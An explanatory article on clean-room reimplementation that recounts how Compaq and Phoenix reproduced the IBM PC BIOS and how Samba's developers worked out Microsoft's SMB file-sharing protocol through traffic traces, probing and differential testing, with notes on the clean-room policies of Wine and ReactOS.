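# Clean-Room Reimplementation: Rebuilding Proprietary Systems from Their Behavior, and How It Compares with Distilling a Trained Model

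## What is clean-room reimplementation, and what can be learned from outside a system?

Clean-room reimplementation means building a working replacement for a piece of software without copying its code. One group studies the original and writes down what it does. Another group, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from that description alone. In the early 1980s the computer maker Compaq and the software firm Phoenix used the method to reproduce the built-in software of the IBM PC, so that other companies' machines could run programs written for IBM's. Other projects have reached a similar end by different routes. Samba is free software that lets other kinds of computer share files with Windows machines, Wine runs Windows programs on systems such as Linux, and ReactOS is a free operating system meant to be compatible with Windows. More recently, developers have used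 AI agents to rebuild programs, and engineers have trained new AI models to imitate the outputs of existing ones. Whether people who can reproduce a system thereby understand it depends a good deal on what they were able to see.

### Programs and the things they depend on

Programmers write source code, which is text in a programming language, with names and comments that a trained person can read. A processor cannot run this text directly, so a tool called a compiler translates it into compiled code (also called "object code"), a long series of numbers that represent very small steps, such as adding two values or copying one to another place in memory. Companies that sell proprietary software usually ship only the compiled code. Compiling removes the comments and most of the names, so a buyer can run the program but will struggle to read it.

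Almost every program relies on other software. A word processor, for example, sends the operating system requests in a fixed form instead of containing instructions for driving every make of disk. The European Union's Software Directive, published on EUR-Lex, defines interfaces as the parts of a program that connect it to other software, hardware or users. Firmware is software that the manufacturer stores in a chip inside the machine. On the IBM PC, the important piece of firmware was the BIOS, which connected the hardware with the programs running on it. It contained about 8 kilobytes of code, according to an account quoted on the question-and-answer site Retrocomputing Stack Exchange. A network protocol lets separate machines communicate by fixing the form and order of the messages they exchange.

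A program written for one system will run on another only if the other system gives the same responses to its requests. Suppose a program checks whether a file exists by trying to open it. Windows returns error number 2 if there is no such file and 5 if the user has no right to open it. If a replacement returned 5 in both cases, it would correctly refuse to open the missing file, but the program would report a permissions problem when it should have created the file. The user can't fix the program because they have only the compiled code. So the replacement has to match the error numbers, the layout of the data, and sometimes the original's mistakes. In PBS's *The Television Program Transcripts*, Compaq co-founder Rod Canion said of his company's description of the BIOS, "It couldn't be close it had to be exact."

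The reference system is the original whose behavior the builders want to match. A clone is an independently written system meant to behave like the reference system. A specification describes in writing what a system must do, without the code that does it. Phoenix's specification included the points where programs call the BIOS and the character tables, according to a former Phoenix worker on the classiccmp mailing list (2004).

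Andrew Tridgell, who started Samba, rejects the word "clone" for it. In *Myths About Samba*, he points out that he released the program in January 1992, a year and a half before Microsoft released Windows NT, which people accuse him of cloning. His dates are right, but Samba is still a clone in the broad sense of the word. Its early versions used a file-sharing product from Digital Equipment Corporation as their reference system, and later versions used Microsoft's software.

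### Four sources of knowledge

Someone who wants to describe a closed system can use published documents, traces of its normal use, deliberate probing, and disassembly. Tracing and probing need only black-box access, which means being able to send a system inputs and see its outputs without looking inside.

Published documents are the easiest source to use, but they are often unreliable. For Samba, the most useful was a 1997 protocol description written mainly by Microsoft. Tridgell (2003) wrote in *How Samba was written* that the public documents as a whole were incomplete and in places inaccurate, but still a very good place to start. Wine's *Clean Room Guidelines* let contributors read Microsoft's documentation for programmers, but advise them to treat it with caution and to skip it if a test is enough. The IBM PC is an exception because IBM printed the BIOS source code itself in a technical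 manual, which could therefore hardly misdescribe the program.

A trace is a recording of what passes between a system and the programs or machines that use it. Tridgell compares working from traces to learning French without books or teachers, by sitting in a café and noting what the customers say and what food then arrives. Linux Journal's *Samba* describes his first attempt, a small program that captured everything Digital's client software sent to the server. He also used a program to record the messages between Microsoft's client machines and servers, and worked out over time which part of a message held a file's size and which held its date. The technique is to vary one thing at a time. If you copy a file of 1,000 bytes, then one of 1,001, and a single number in the recording goes up by one, that number is probably the size.

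Passive observation is limited to the requests that programs happen to make. A trace will also contain few errors, because working programs don't cause many.

Probing fills part of that gap. It means sending a system inputs chosen to reveal how it responds, including deliberate errors. Tridgell wrote programs that asked for a file that didn't exist, supplied too little space for the reply, or opened a file belonging to someone else, and noted the error code each returned. He then automated the work. One field in the protocol could hold about 64 thousand different command numbers, so he had a program try them all and keep those that drew any reply other than "not implemented". Wine's contributors similarly write small programs that check how a Windows function behaves. These become conformance tests, which record the behavior of Windows and check that Wine does the same. According to *Working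 on Wine Part 1* by CodeWeavers, a company that works on Wine, most changes to the project must come with such tests.

Probing covers only the inputs that someone has thought of and has time to try. A tester can easily try sixty-four thousand commands one at a time, but there are roughly 280 trillion sequences of three commands, even before counting the data that goes with each command.

Disassembly is the only source that shows the inside of a program. It turns a compiled program back into readable machine instructions, but it doesn't recover the names and comments. A patient reader can still find things that outside tests would probably miss, such as a special case for one rare input. In Tridgell's version of the analogy, disassembly is like taking a scalpel to the waiter when you could just talk to him. He argues against it because it often leads to very poor code in the new program and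 might be legally controversial. Stefan Dösinger, a developer writing on the Wine mailing list (2025), reported that in 20 years he had solved only two bugs by reading an application's instructions, and that logs of the application's requests were far more useful.

That is decent evidence that people can learn a lot without disassembly. It is weaker evidence that they miss nothing, because both men work on projects that don't disassemble Microsoft's code, and Dösinger was talking about applications that run on Windows, not Windows itself.

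In Sony v. Connectix, a case about a PlayStation emulator, a US appeals court also listed four methods, but divided them differently: reading about a program, watching it run, examining its instructions at rest, and examining them while the program runs. (Digital Law Online, a site about software law, reprints the passage.) The court's list splits disassembly in two and groups normal use with probing. The distinction between listening and probing matters more for what outsiders can know, because a builder who only listens learns what existing programs need, while probing also teaches something about requests those programs haven't made yet.

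The phrase "reverse engineering" doesn't help here because people use it differently. The court applies it to all four of the methods it describes, Canion uses it to mean working out how a finished product works, and Tridgell reserves it for disassembly and similar tools and asks people to say "network analysis" when they talk about Samba.

### What the "clean room" forbids

A clean room is a rule about who may see what, not a technique for studying a system. According to Digital Law Online's *New Software from Old*, the team that describes the original may read its source code if that is available, work backwards from the compiled code, test the program, or study the manuals. The restriction applies to the people who write the clone. A clean-room clone can therefore be based on complete inside knowledge of the original, as long as that knowledge reached the writers only as a description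 of behavior.

Developers have disagreed about what "clean-room" requires. In December 2005 a contributor to the discussion of ReactOS's *IP Policy* complained that the same person had read the compiled Windows code and written the ReactOS replacement. Edwards (2005), a developer on both ReactOS and Wine, proposed allowing disassembly only after other ways of getting the information had failed. The next month he told the ReactOS mailing list that the problem was partly the term itself. To Americans, it meant that one person takes the thing apart and documents it and another implements it, while in some other countries the same person could do both. The project adopted the American meaning and announced that it would audit all its code and rewrite anything that failed.

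Wine uses the term in yet another way. Its guidelines don't call for a second team, so the contributor who tests a Windows function may also write Wine's version of it. They do bar contributors from looking at Microsoft's code and from some indirect ways of seeing it, such as writing a test that prints out an internal table or logging the calls that Microsoft's own components make while running inside Wine. Contributors may not look at ReactOS code either, because the Wine project considers the methods behind much of it unsuitable. However, a message on the Wine mailing list pointed out an old comment in Wine's source that began by citing a disassembly of Windows NT. Another developer replied that a clean room had always permitted disassembly on the describing side.

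### The two-team procedure

This separation exists because of copyright, which protects a program's code as written but not the function the code performs, so describing the function doesn't infringe. Similarly, an EU directive quoted in a judgment on BAILII leaves unprotected the ideas and principles behind a program, including those behind its interfaces. But Digital Law Online warns that a programmer who has read someone else's code can copy it unconsciously, as George Harrison did with a song. A US court found that his "My Sweet Lord" infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine", which he had heard years before. Programmers who have never seen the original code can't copy it this way. Patents and trade secrets follow other rules, and Reed Smith's *Clean room coding in the age of AI* cautions that a clean room is no defense against claims based on either.

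IPWatchdog's *Preventing an IP Infection* (2023), a guide for companies, sets out the full version of the procedure. It runs roughly as follows.

1. The company writes down the rules: the purpose of the project, where the two rooms are, who may enter each, how the teams may communicate, and which documents and tools each will use. (Tools matter because a tool can leave the same marks in two unrelated programs, and someone may later mistake those marks for copying.) Everyone involved signs.
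2. The describing team, in the "dirty room", studies the original and writes a specification.
3. A reviewer reads the specification and looks for anything that belongs to the original's owner, above all code. If some has slipped in, the reviewer marks it and sends the document back, as many times as it takes. Digital Law Online says that this reader is generally a lawyer.
4. The writing team, in the clean room, builds the clone from the approved specification.
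5. If the specification is unclear, the writers put a question in writing, with a copy to the reviewer. The answer goes to the reviewer first, who can send it back just like the specification. Every question on file should have a matching reply.
6. The reviewer may compare the finished clone with the original, by eye or with a comparison tool. If someone has broken the rules, the company may have to remove people from the project or, at worst, begin again with new writers.

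Real projects have been both looser and stricter than this. In Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion*, Canion describes one man who read IBM's code, wrote the specification and passed it to another who had never seen the code. According to its former worker, Phoenix looked for programmers who had never written for the IBM PC's family of processors, and had another group do the testing.

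The hard judgment comes in step 3, because a specification can be so detailed that it paraphrases the code. One person on Retrocomputing Stack Exchange gave the example of the BIOS routine for the serial port. A specification could list only the values a program passes in and gets back, or it could also list every byte to send, in order, and the port to send it to. The person asked whether the longer version still describes function. The people who answered, who say they aren't lawyers, essentially recommended making the specification "as detailed as necessary", keeping the writers well away from IBM's code, and saving proof of having done so. A commenter added that some of the chip-specific detail came from Intel's data sheets, so IBM could hardly claim it.

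At Compaq, one man learned how IBM's BIOS worked by reading its code, and another wrote the new one knowing only what it had to do. The result shows that a good enough specification will produce a good enough clone, but not that anyone could have written that specification from the outside, because nobody there had to try. Samba and Wine are much better tests of that, though the reservation about the old comment applies to Wine. ReactOS falls somewhere in between. Bragin (2007) told a newcomer to the project that he could disassemble Windows code if he turned his findings into documents or test cases for others to use. Bragin presumed that Wine's developers used test cases in this way, which Wine's present rules forbid.

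| Project | Main sources | Disassembly of the original | Did the people who studied the original also write the clone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaq and Phoenix (IBM PC BIOS) | Published documents, including IBM's printed source code | Not needed | No |
| Samba | Traces and probing, with public documents as a start | Ruled out | Yes |
| Wine | Probing with test programs; Microsoft's documentation, used warily | Ruled out, though an old code comment cites it | Yes, the rules allow it |
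| ReactOS | Disassembly for some of the code, passed on as documents or test cases | Used | Some did, until the project required separate people in 2006 |

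## How did Compaq and Phoenix reproduce the IBM PC's BIOS?

IBM built its Personal Computer quickly, mostly from parts it bought. In PBS's program, Bill Lowe, who led the early planning, recalls the chairman telling him that anything at IBM took four years and three hundred people. Lowe promised a product in one year, using other companies' technology and software. The processor came from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, which kept the right to sell its own version, MS-DOS, to other manufacturers. When the PC went on sale in August 1981, competitors could buy nearly everything in it. The important exception was the 8-kilobyte BIOS, which IBM had under copyright.

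### What the BIOS did

When a user switches the machine on, the processor first runs the BIOS. The Starman, a website about start-up code, lists what a typical BIOS does. It tests the processor, the memory and the chips on the main board, and adds up its own bytes to check that none has changed. It runs any firmware on add-on cards, sets up a small area of memory for its own records, looks for a disk with an operating system, and then hands over control.

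After that, programs can still call the BIOS to write to the screen, read a disk or report a key press. Each group of services has its own interrupt number. To print the letter B, a program puts the code for B in one of the processor's registers (small storage slots inside the chip), puts a number in another register to select the screen operation, and issues interrupt 10 (interrupt numbers are in base 16). The processor looks up entry 10 in a table at the bottom of memory, finds the address of the BIOS's screen routine and jumps there. When the routine finishes, the program resumes. The programmer doesn't need to know anything about the chip that drives the screen, or where the routine is in the BIOS.

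A replacement BIOS had to accept the same interrupt numbers, use the same registers and return the same results as IBM's. Gareth Edwards (2025) argues in *The Man Who Beat IBM* that a clone's hardware was easy to build and that the hard part was replacing the BIOS without infringing IBM's copyright.

### A listing that anyone could read

IBM printed the BIOS source code in its *Technical Reference* manual, where each group of routines began with comments on how to call it. Those comments alone were enough to specify a BIOS that would run the operating system, but not one that would run every program that bypassed the normal calls. The edition from IBM (1984) also listed the interrupts, showed the layout of the BIOS's memory, and described the interrupt table entries that had special meanings.

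IBM had published the BIOS listing, so the people who described the BIOS had little to discover. The difficulty was showing that the new code was not derived from a listing that every interested programmer could have read. In *Clones*, a chapter of his book *Accidental Empires*, the computer journalist Cringely calls the listing a trap. He argues that by publishing it, IBM made it hard for any rival to claim that its programmers had never seen the code. He adds that IBM's staff weren't much worried about copies anyway, because they believed that competitors would always pay more for parts.

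It's less certain that IBM meant it as a trap, and Cringely doesn't cite anyone at IBM who said so. Compaq's Rod Canion thought IBM had simply rushed the product out and hadn't believed much in the market.

IBM never published the code for one part of the machine's firmware, a 32-kilobyte version of the BASIC programming language stored in four other chips. HBP, a contributor to the classiccmp mailing list, knew of no clone maker that had put a BASIC in its own chips. Compaq supplied one on disk instead and named the file BASICA, as IBM did, so that users' existing scripts would still find it.

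### Compaq's two people, or fifteen

Canion and two colleagues had left Texas Instruments to start a company, and in January 1982 he had the idea of a portable computer that would run the IBM PC's software. Their lawyers told them that anyone who had even glanced at IBM's BIOS listing could taint the project, so one man read the code and another wrote the replacement. Canion told the Internet History Podcast that the finished specification was handed over as if through a doorway or a window. The team needed nine months. Compaq announced the Portable in November 1982 and began selling it early the next year.

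Other accounts describe a different method. Cringely writes that clone makers treated IBM's chip as a black box, recording its inputs and outputs, guessing what happened in between, and testing the guesses. Chuck Guzis relayed a similar account on the classiccmp list from a former Compaq employee, who said the team that described the BIOS had never looked at the source code. Leonard replied that he thought this would have taken considerably longer than a year.

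Canion's version is better supported because he ran the company, while Guzis was repeating what someone had told him and Cringely was explaining the general technique. But Canion was speaking about thirty years later. Someone who had read the listing could also have run the chip to check his reading, which might be how the other story began.

Accounts also disagree about the size of the job. Cringely writes that it took fifteen senior programmers several months and cost $1 million. The cost figure has long been repeated, but it seems to originate in his book. He put the chapter online much later, but his *But Wait, There's More!* (2013) dates the end of the original writing to about January 1991 and says the publisher let him add only two chapters, at the end, for the 1996 edition. That puts the claim about eight years after the work, and he names no source for it. PCjs' *Remembering COMPAQ*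 (2016) says the whole system "reportedly" cost "around a million dollars". In his interview, Canion mentions two software people and no cost.

Fifteen people working for six months is seven and a half years of work, so $1 million comes to about $133,000 per year of work. That is far more than a programmer earned in 1982, so the total would have to include much more than wages. In Oxide and Friends' *Silicon Cowboys* (2021), a podcast episode, a host who had read Canion's book *Open* says that Compaq raised $1.5 million in February 1982 and another $8.5 million in September. A million would have been most of the first round. Compaq could have spent that much by the end of the year, but probably on making the entire machine compatible, including testing and work on the operating system, rather than on the BIOS alone, which was 8 kilobytes that one man wrote from another man's description.

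### Programs that went around the BIOS

IBM asked programmers to use the numbered services, but many didn't, mainly because the services were slow. A program that wrote directly to screen memory could be 5 to 20 times as fast as one that made system calls, and customers noticed. The letter B could therefore reach the screen in at least four ways, and a clone maker had to copy something different to support each one.

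| How the program put a letter on the screen | What the clone had to match |
|---|---|
| Asked the operating system | The operating system's services |
| Issued BIOS interrupt 10 | The interrupt number, the registers and the results |
| Jumped directly to the address of the screen routine in IBM's chip | The position of that routine |
| Wrote the letter into the screen's memory | The address and layout of that memory, and so the display hardware |

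The third way is to jump straight to a routine's location in the chip, which saves a little time. If programs go through the interrupt table, the writer of a new BIOS can put the screen routine anywhere and enter its address in the table. But suppose IBM's screen routine begins 4,197 bytes into the chip and a program jumps straight there. On a clone with a different layout, the processor might land halfway through the keyboard code, and the program would probably crash. The clone therefore needs a working entry point to its screen routine at exactly byte 4,197.

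A clone's BIOS can provide a routine at byte 4,197 without copying IBM's instructions. The writer can put a short jump instruction there that sends the processor to the real routine, which can be any length and sit anywhere there is room. The clone maker does have to copy the list of positions, so the specification must include it. The number 4,197 came from the order in which IBM's programmers had written their code and the length of each piece, not from anything needed to print a letter. It became a requirement because commercial software relied on it.

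Data raised the same problem. Entry 1E of the interrupt table holds the address of a list of disk-drive settings rather than of a service, and programs could read that list directly. XenoCopy, a disk utility released in 1983, relied on it. Its later versions ran on almost any machine with compatible interrupts 10 and 13 (for the screen and the disks), a proper entry 1E, and screen memory at one of IBM's two addresses.

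XenoCopy's publisher hoped to license it to IBM and wanted the first version to run only on a genuine IBM PC, so the author had it check a location in IBM's BASIC chips. *PC World* then used that version to compare clones and called it the acid test of compatibility. A clone without that piece of IBM's BASIC would have failed the test even if its BIOS was excellent.

The printed listing gave the position of every routine and table, but not which of those positions other people's programs depended on. Clone makers had to find that out by running the programs, much as the developers of Samba and Wine later did with Windows software.

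### Testing against the software people bought

Canion attributes Compaq's results to "a bull-headed commitment to making all the software run". He reasoned that if some programs failed, customers would have no confidence that the next one would work. He says he was shocked to learn that competitors had settled for less than full compatibility. He guessed that they wanted to be first and that achieving it took a long time.

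The best-documented case is Microsoft Flight Simulator. During development, Compaq's engineers found that it wouldn't run on their machine. Bruce Artwick, whose company subLOGIC had written the program, traced the problem to what he described as a bug in one of Intel's chips. Compaq had to make its computer behave as the IBM PC did, including the bug. Copying a reference system's mistakes because existing programs depend on them is called bug compatibility. Reading the BIOS listing would not have revealed this bug, because it wasn't in the BIOS.

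Software could also fail on faster computers, because some publishers protected their floppy disks against copying with schemes that depended on the original machine's timing. According to PCjs, Compaq made its later machines slow down automatically whenever a floppy drive was spinning, and its writer doesn't know of IBM ever doing this. Compaq also reworked the operating system. Canion says that Compaq licensed its version back to Microsoft, which sold it to other manufacturers, and that both companies kept quiet about the arrangement.

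The selling point "100 percent compatible" was close to the truth. Leonard, in a message that Lee quotes, remembered the first Compaq as the only compatible he had used that ran everything the IBM did except BASIC programs. Lee replied that no other clone got past about 95 percent until the Phoenix BIOS came along. Both accounts are from memory, and no list of programs supports the percentage. Compaq's machine also couldn't run IBM's diagnostic software, although a cheaper clone, the Leading Edge Model D, later could.

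By 1984 reviewers usually tested a machine's compatibility by running Flight Simulator and the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3. Manufacturers adjusted their BIOS whenever somebody found another program that failed. When *PC Magazine* asked 31 makers of supposedly compatible machines for samples that year, 14 declined.

### Phoenix sells a BIOS to everyone else

Compaq kept its BIOS for its own computers, while Phoenix, a software firm, wrote one to license to any manufacturer. History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios* dates Phoenix's work from 1983 to May 1984. At both companies, the people who read IBM's listing didn't write the code.

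Phoenix was stricter than Compaq in choosing its writers. Its programmers had worked on a Texas Instruments processor, the 9900, instead of the PC's Intel family. They would have had to learn the PC's processor on the job, but they were very unlikely to have already picked up IBM's methods. Phoenix also recorded what passed between the two groups. A former employee heard that the code looked appropriately odd, which could have helped if it had to be compared with IBM's in court.

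The sources give few details. That employee had turned down a place on the project, and History of Information takes its description from an encyclopedia article. Accounts differ on whether one engineer or several wrote the whole BIOS, but they agree on the separation and the reason for it.

This was partly because computer makers that licensed the BIOS would be exposed if IBM sued. According to the same employee, they would have been reluctant to buy without an assurance that Phoenix could prove its case. Phoenix later backed this assurance by offering liability insurance with its software for imitators of IBM's next model, the AT, according to *IBM Competitors Scramble to Produce Clones of Firm's Personal Computer AT*, a press article from April 1985.

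### Columbia, Eagle and Corona

Columbia Data Products released the MPC 1600, an IBM PC clone, in June 1982, before Compaq released its own. Columbia may also have used a clean room before Compaq did. The Computer History Museum's *Send in the Clones* calls the MPC 1600 the first IBM PC clone and says that Columbia's engineers recreated the BIOS without looking at IBM's code.

In May 1983 the research firm Future Computing put Columbia and Compaq together at the top of its compatibility ranking, followed by Corona Data Systems and then Eagle Computer. Columbia's own sales brochure that November was consistent with this ranking. Columbia University, which is unrelated to the company, provided better evidence in January 1984, when it reported that its file-transfer program Kermit ran unchanged on the Columbia and Compaq machines but not on Eagle's.

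IBM sued Eagle and Corona in early 1984, some months after Apple won a similar case against Franklin. According to dfarq's blog history *Eagle Computer*, Eagle had worked out how IBM's BIOS functioned without separating the people who read IBM's code from those who wrote Eagle's. Eagle and IBM settled at once, and neither paid the other. Eagle didn't have to recall the computers it had already sold, but it stopped selling until it had a new BIOS. Corona also settled.

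The two firms IBM accused of copying also had the lower compatibility ratings, which is a little surprising because a copied BIOS should match very well. Either they copied only parts of it, or their problems lay elsewhere. The hardware is a possible cause, because programs that bypass the BIOS depend on it (see the last row of the table above).

The lawsuits don't explain which companies survived. Canion remembered that the companies that copied out of the manual "ended up getting sued and shut down", but Eagle stayed in business after its settlement. Two months after the suit, Eagle reported a quarterly loss of $7 to $9 million, which it blamed on delays in shipping the revised machines, and Los Angeles Times (1985) put its loss for the 1984 fiscal year at $26.4 million. Columbia, which IBM didn't sue, lost $28.7 million in nine months, according to the April 1985 article. The magazine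 publisher David Bunnell attributed both firms' trouble to IBM's very efficient manufacturing and its ability to cut prices whenever it liked, in a television program summarized in smoliva's *Computer Chronicles Revisited 28*.

Compaq sold a portable when IBM didn't have one. The Internet History Podcast puts its first-year sales at $111 million from 53,000 machines, while Computer History Museum's *Compaq Portable* says more than $150 million. The lower number is probably right, because the host who had read Canion's book also gives it.

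Some manufacturers kept copying even when they could have licensed a replacement. In 1987 the Japanese company Matsushita agreed to pay a penalty for putting an illegal copy of IBM's BIOS in the computers it exported. Customs officers in Seattle had discovered the copy during a routine computer analysis, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Matsushita to Pay IBM Over Infringement*.

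## How did Samba learn Microsoft's file-sharing protocol from network traffic?

Unlike Compaq and Phoenix, which could read IBM's code before describing it, Samba's developers had no printed listing. They worked out Microsoft's file-sharing protocol mainly by recording the network traffic of machines that used it and sending those machines test requests. This was enough to build a file server that many sites came to rely on. The method was much slower for the software that manages a company's user accounts, and they finished that part only after the European Commission had made Microsoft hand over its documents.

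Tridgell credits the design of the protocol, SMB (Server Message Block), to Barry Feigenbaum of IBM in early 1983. Feigenbaum left room for extensions, and several companies added some, but according to Tridgell only Microsoft kept part of its additions secret. Microsoft's clients (the computers that request files) often didn't work correctly with servers (the computers that supply them) that lacked those additions. Tridgell had written his program to work with Digital's software, and he learned nearly two years after first releasing it that it also worked with DOS and Windows machines.

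### Where the documents stopped

Tridgell wrote his first server purely from recordings of network traffic. His colleague Jeremy Allison says in Blair, *Virtual Interview with Jeremy Allison and Andrew Tridgell*, that he couldn't work that way and started from a specification by the standards group X/Open. He found it pretty accurate for the basic commands, but it didn't fully describe the features that came from OS/2, an operating system Microsoft developed with IBM. Long file names depended on those features, and the specification described the data they needed only as "level-specific structures".

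Neither man could get past this for a while. Then Allison picked up a book on OS/2 programming in a shop and realized that OS/2 must already have a layout for long file names in memory. He guessed that Microsoft had sent that layout over the network, one field after another. The guess relied on his sense of how Microsoft's programmers liked to work, and he could check it against a real client. He wrote the code during a week at home with flu, and apart from a few bugs it worked. Tridgell, who dates the code to October 1994, called it a giant step forward.

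Samba's developers had to use a different method for passwords. Microsoft's older log-in scheme used a secret constant, which the company would reveal only to people who signed a non-disclosure agreement. Samba's developers couldn't sign one because they published their source code. So Allison asked a Microsoft programmer a more innocent-sounding question, which was what a particular password would turn into at the second stage of the calculation. The scheme made a key from the password and used it to encrypt the constant. The same key also decrypts, so the password and the answer were enough to recover the constant. Allison then looked at the raw bytes of Microsoft's client program and found the constant there, in a field of zeros.

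### Listening, and provoking errors

When the documents were no longer enough, the developers relied on traces and deliberate errors. In his slides *Network Analysis Techniques*, Tridgell also uses the error codes to work out the order of a server's checks.

Suppose a client asks for a file that doesn't exist and also leaves too little room for the reply. If the server returns "no such file", it probably looked for the file before it checked the space.

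This order can matter to ordinary programs. Windows speeds up file sharing with opportunistic locks, or oplocks, which let a client keep a file's data in memory while no other client is using the file. When another client opens the file, the server "breaks" the oplock by telling the first client to send back its changes. A program can also open a file in a mode that bars everyone else from opening it. Allison reasoned that if this mode barred the second client anyway, the server could refuse it at once without breaking the oplock.

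The specification didn't cover this point. Allison expected his version to be fast, but it made a number of programs fail. Parts of Windows 95 relied on the second request breaking the oplock, even though the server was going to refuse that request, so Samba had to break the oplock before refusing. Allison suspected that Microsoft had previously tested its client only against its own server.

### The protocol scanner

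The program that tried every command number was the first stage of what Tridgell calls a protocol scanner. After finding an undocumented command, the scanner determines what that command does.

1. It adds one byte of blank data to the command, then two, then three, until the reply changes. The length at which this happens is probably the right one.
2. It replaces the blanks with something meaningful, such as a file name, a directory name or a user name, until the reply changes again. After many attempts it hits on a combination that the server accepts without an error.
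3. It sends the accepted command and follows it with commands that the developers already understand, to ask the server for details of its files. If a file's date is different from before, the new command probably sets dates.

The scanner works because it can find the command, the length and the contents one at a time. Guessing all three at once would take far too many attempts. It takes 65,536 attempts to find the commands, and a few dozen more might find the length of the data for one of them. This depends on the server returning different errors for different mistakes. If it returned "invalid request" for everything, the attempts would reveal almost nothing. The last step can also fail, because a command might change something that none of the known commands reports.

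### Sending the same requests to two servers

The scanner tests one command at a time, but some behavior appears only when several commands interact. To find it, Tridgell used differential testing, sending the same inputs to the reference system and the clone and looking for differences in their responses. In his French café analogy, he wrote a virtual waiter and sent the same random series of phrases to it and to a real waiter.

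File locks are a good example. A program locks part of a file so that two users don't change it at once. If a booking program is changing a record in bytes 200 to 299, it asks the server for a write lock on those bytes, and the server should refuse other users' locks there until the program releases it. Several programs can normally hold read locks on the same bytes, but nobody else can then get a write lock on them.

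In January 2000, Tridgell wrote a test that used a fixed list of questions to check how a server handles locks. *CVS update* (Tridgell, 2000), one of the notices sent out with each change to Samba's code, lists the results for three systems. The table below gives the results for five of the fourteen questions.

| Can a program do this? | Windows NT 4 | Samba at the time | Windows 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
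| Set two overlapping write locks of its own | No | Yes | No |
| Set the same write lock twice | No | Yes | No |
| Put a write lock over its own read lock | No | Yes | No |
| Put a read lock over its own write lock | Yes | Yes | No |
| Set a read lock that overlaps one from a different connection | Yes | Yes | No |

Samba differed from NT on six of the fourteen points, each time by allowing something that NT refused. Samba and NT both refused overlapping write locks from two connections. Windows 95 differed from NT on five points, each time by refusing something that NT allowed, and Tridgell noted that he didn't understand why. Because Microsoft's own products behaved differently, he had to choose which to follow, and he decided to match NT exactly.

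A fixed list of tests covers only the cases its author has thought of. Tridgell's *CVS update* of 3 May 2000 announced locktest, a "nasty lock testing program" that generates its own tests. According to its source code (Tridgell, 1999), locktest opens two connections to each of two servers and opens the same file twice on each connection. It then generates 1,000 random operations. About 45 percent set a lock, 25 percent release one, and 30 percent close the file and reopen it. All the locks fall within 100 bytes, so they often collide. Each request carries one of three process numbers, including 65,535, which Tridgell added to "see if its magic".

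There are about 121,000 different lock requests, counting every combination of position, length, type, connection, open file and process number. These form about 15 billion pairs, so the program can only sample them.

It sends each operation to both servers and moves on if the two result codes match. Suppose that they match until operation 700, when Windows grants a lock and Samba refuses it. The cause could be in any of the 699 earlier operations, most of which are irrelevant. Tridgell's solution was backtracking:

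1. The program closes and deletes the test file on both servers and opens a fresh one, so that no old locks remain.
2. It leaves out a block of about half the operations and runs the rest.
3. If the servers still disagree at some point, it discards the block for good. If they now agree, it puts the block back.
4. It works through the list like this, halves the size of the block, and repeats until it is leaving out single operations and can't discard any more.

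An older variant, Debian's *locktest2.c*, leaves out one operation at a time, which could take hundreds of reruns for a list of 700, while removing half the list at once may take only one rerun.

The remaining sequence can be very short. The source code still contains six sequences of three or four lock operations each, which are switched off. Tridgell probably pasted them in from the program's output, because the format is almost the same. In one, a client sets a read lock of length zero at byte 2, then a one-byte read lock at byte 1, and then a write lock of length zero at byte 0. All six include a lock of length zero, which someone writing tests by hand could easily leave out because locking no bytes makes little sense.

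On the day he announced the program, Tridgell reported that NT failed the test against itself. The next day, in his *CVS update* of 4 May 2000, he gave a simpler example that needed only two open files on one connection, and reported that Windows 2000 had the same bug. Malmberg (2000), in *CVS update*, quotes his description of an NT bug from the tests, in which the server sometimes refused a lock it should have granted. The program also found an off-by-one error in Samba, and Leighton (2000), in *CVS update*, quotes Allison's note that he had fixed it.

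Comparing two servers can show that they differ, but not which one is wrong. Tridgell could call NT's refusal a bug only because he had his own idea of what a lock was for. If the reference system behaves inconsistently, the clone has no definite behavior to match. Tridgell's *CVS update* of June 2000 introduced a version of locktest that mixed SMB with NFS, the usual file-sharing protocol on Unix, but NT's NFS locking was so badly broken that he had nothing to compare Samba with.

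Random testing also missed some faults. In February 2003, Shivanna posted a short test he had written that exposed another fault in Samba's locks (Shivanna, 2003, *Byte range locking*). Allison, posting as jra, fixed it and added a version of the test to Samba's collection (jra, 2003, *Byte range locking*). Tridgell said in an interview with Antoniades (*Talking pizza and packets with Samba co-founder Tridge*) that the team still discovered new things about SMB all the time, and often wrote a test for each so that later versions would also get it right.

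### Tricks for harder cases

When two Microsoft machines connect, they settle on certain options, and a recording of their traffic shows only those. Tridgell got around this with a proxy, a small program that sits between the machines and changes messages on the way. In *OT* (tridge, 2003), a post to a Samba mailing list, he described replacing the names of some log-in methods with meaningless ones, for example GSS-SPNEGO with GSS-XXXXXX. This forced two Windows 2000 machines to use an alternative method, and he worked out the structure of the log-in messages by watching them. He could also make Windows machines use an older version of the protocol with each other.

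Samba's developers also had to learn what each error number meant. Microsoft's client could print a message for each error, so Tridgell's slides describe probing the client instead of the server. The developer changes Samba's server to return error 1 for a file named test_1.dat, error 2 for test_2.dat, and so on. He then has the client open all the files up to test_999.dat and records the messages it prints.

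Andrew Bartlett, another Samba developer, extended the idea. Windows had an older set of error numbers from DOS and a newer set from NT, and Samba needed a mapping between them. Bartlett modified a Samba log-in server to return a chosen DOS error for each test user, then tried to log in to a Windows 2000 machine as those users. The Windows machine checked each log-in with the Samba server, received the DOS error number, translated it into its NT equivalent, and sent that back.

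Windows ignores the difference between capital and small letters in file names, so Samba also had to know which characters Windows treats as the same in every alphabet. Comparing all 65,536 characters in pairs would take about 2 billion tests. Instead, the developers used a program that went through the characters once. For each character, it opened a file whose name contained that character and added the character's number to the file. Windows treats the names containing A and a as the same, so their numbers, 65 and 97, end up in the same file. At the end, each file lists one group of equivalent characters.

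Some log-in messages contain a hash, a short number that a formula computes from several pieces of information. To find out which pieces, the developer uses a proxy to overwrite one candidate at a time, such as the user's name, the machine's name or the time. If the log-in still works with the machine's name overwritten, the hash presumably doesn't depend on it. A failed log-in is weaker evidence, because the server might have needed the name for something else. Once the developer knows the inputs, he still has to guess how the formula combines them.

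### Talking to the waiter and dissecting him

Tridgell first wrote down the café comparison for a submission in the European Commission's case against Microsoft, to help judges who knew little about software. In the comparison, ordering from a waiter shows only how he responds, while dissecting him, which stands for disassembling the software, might show why he responds that way.

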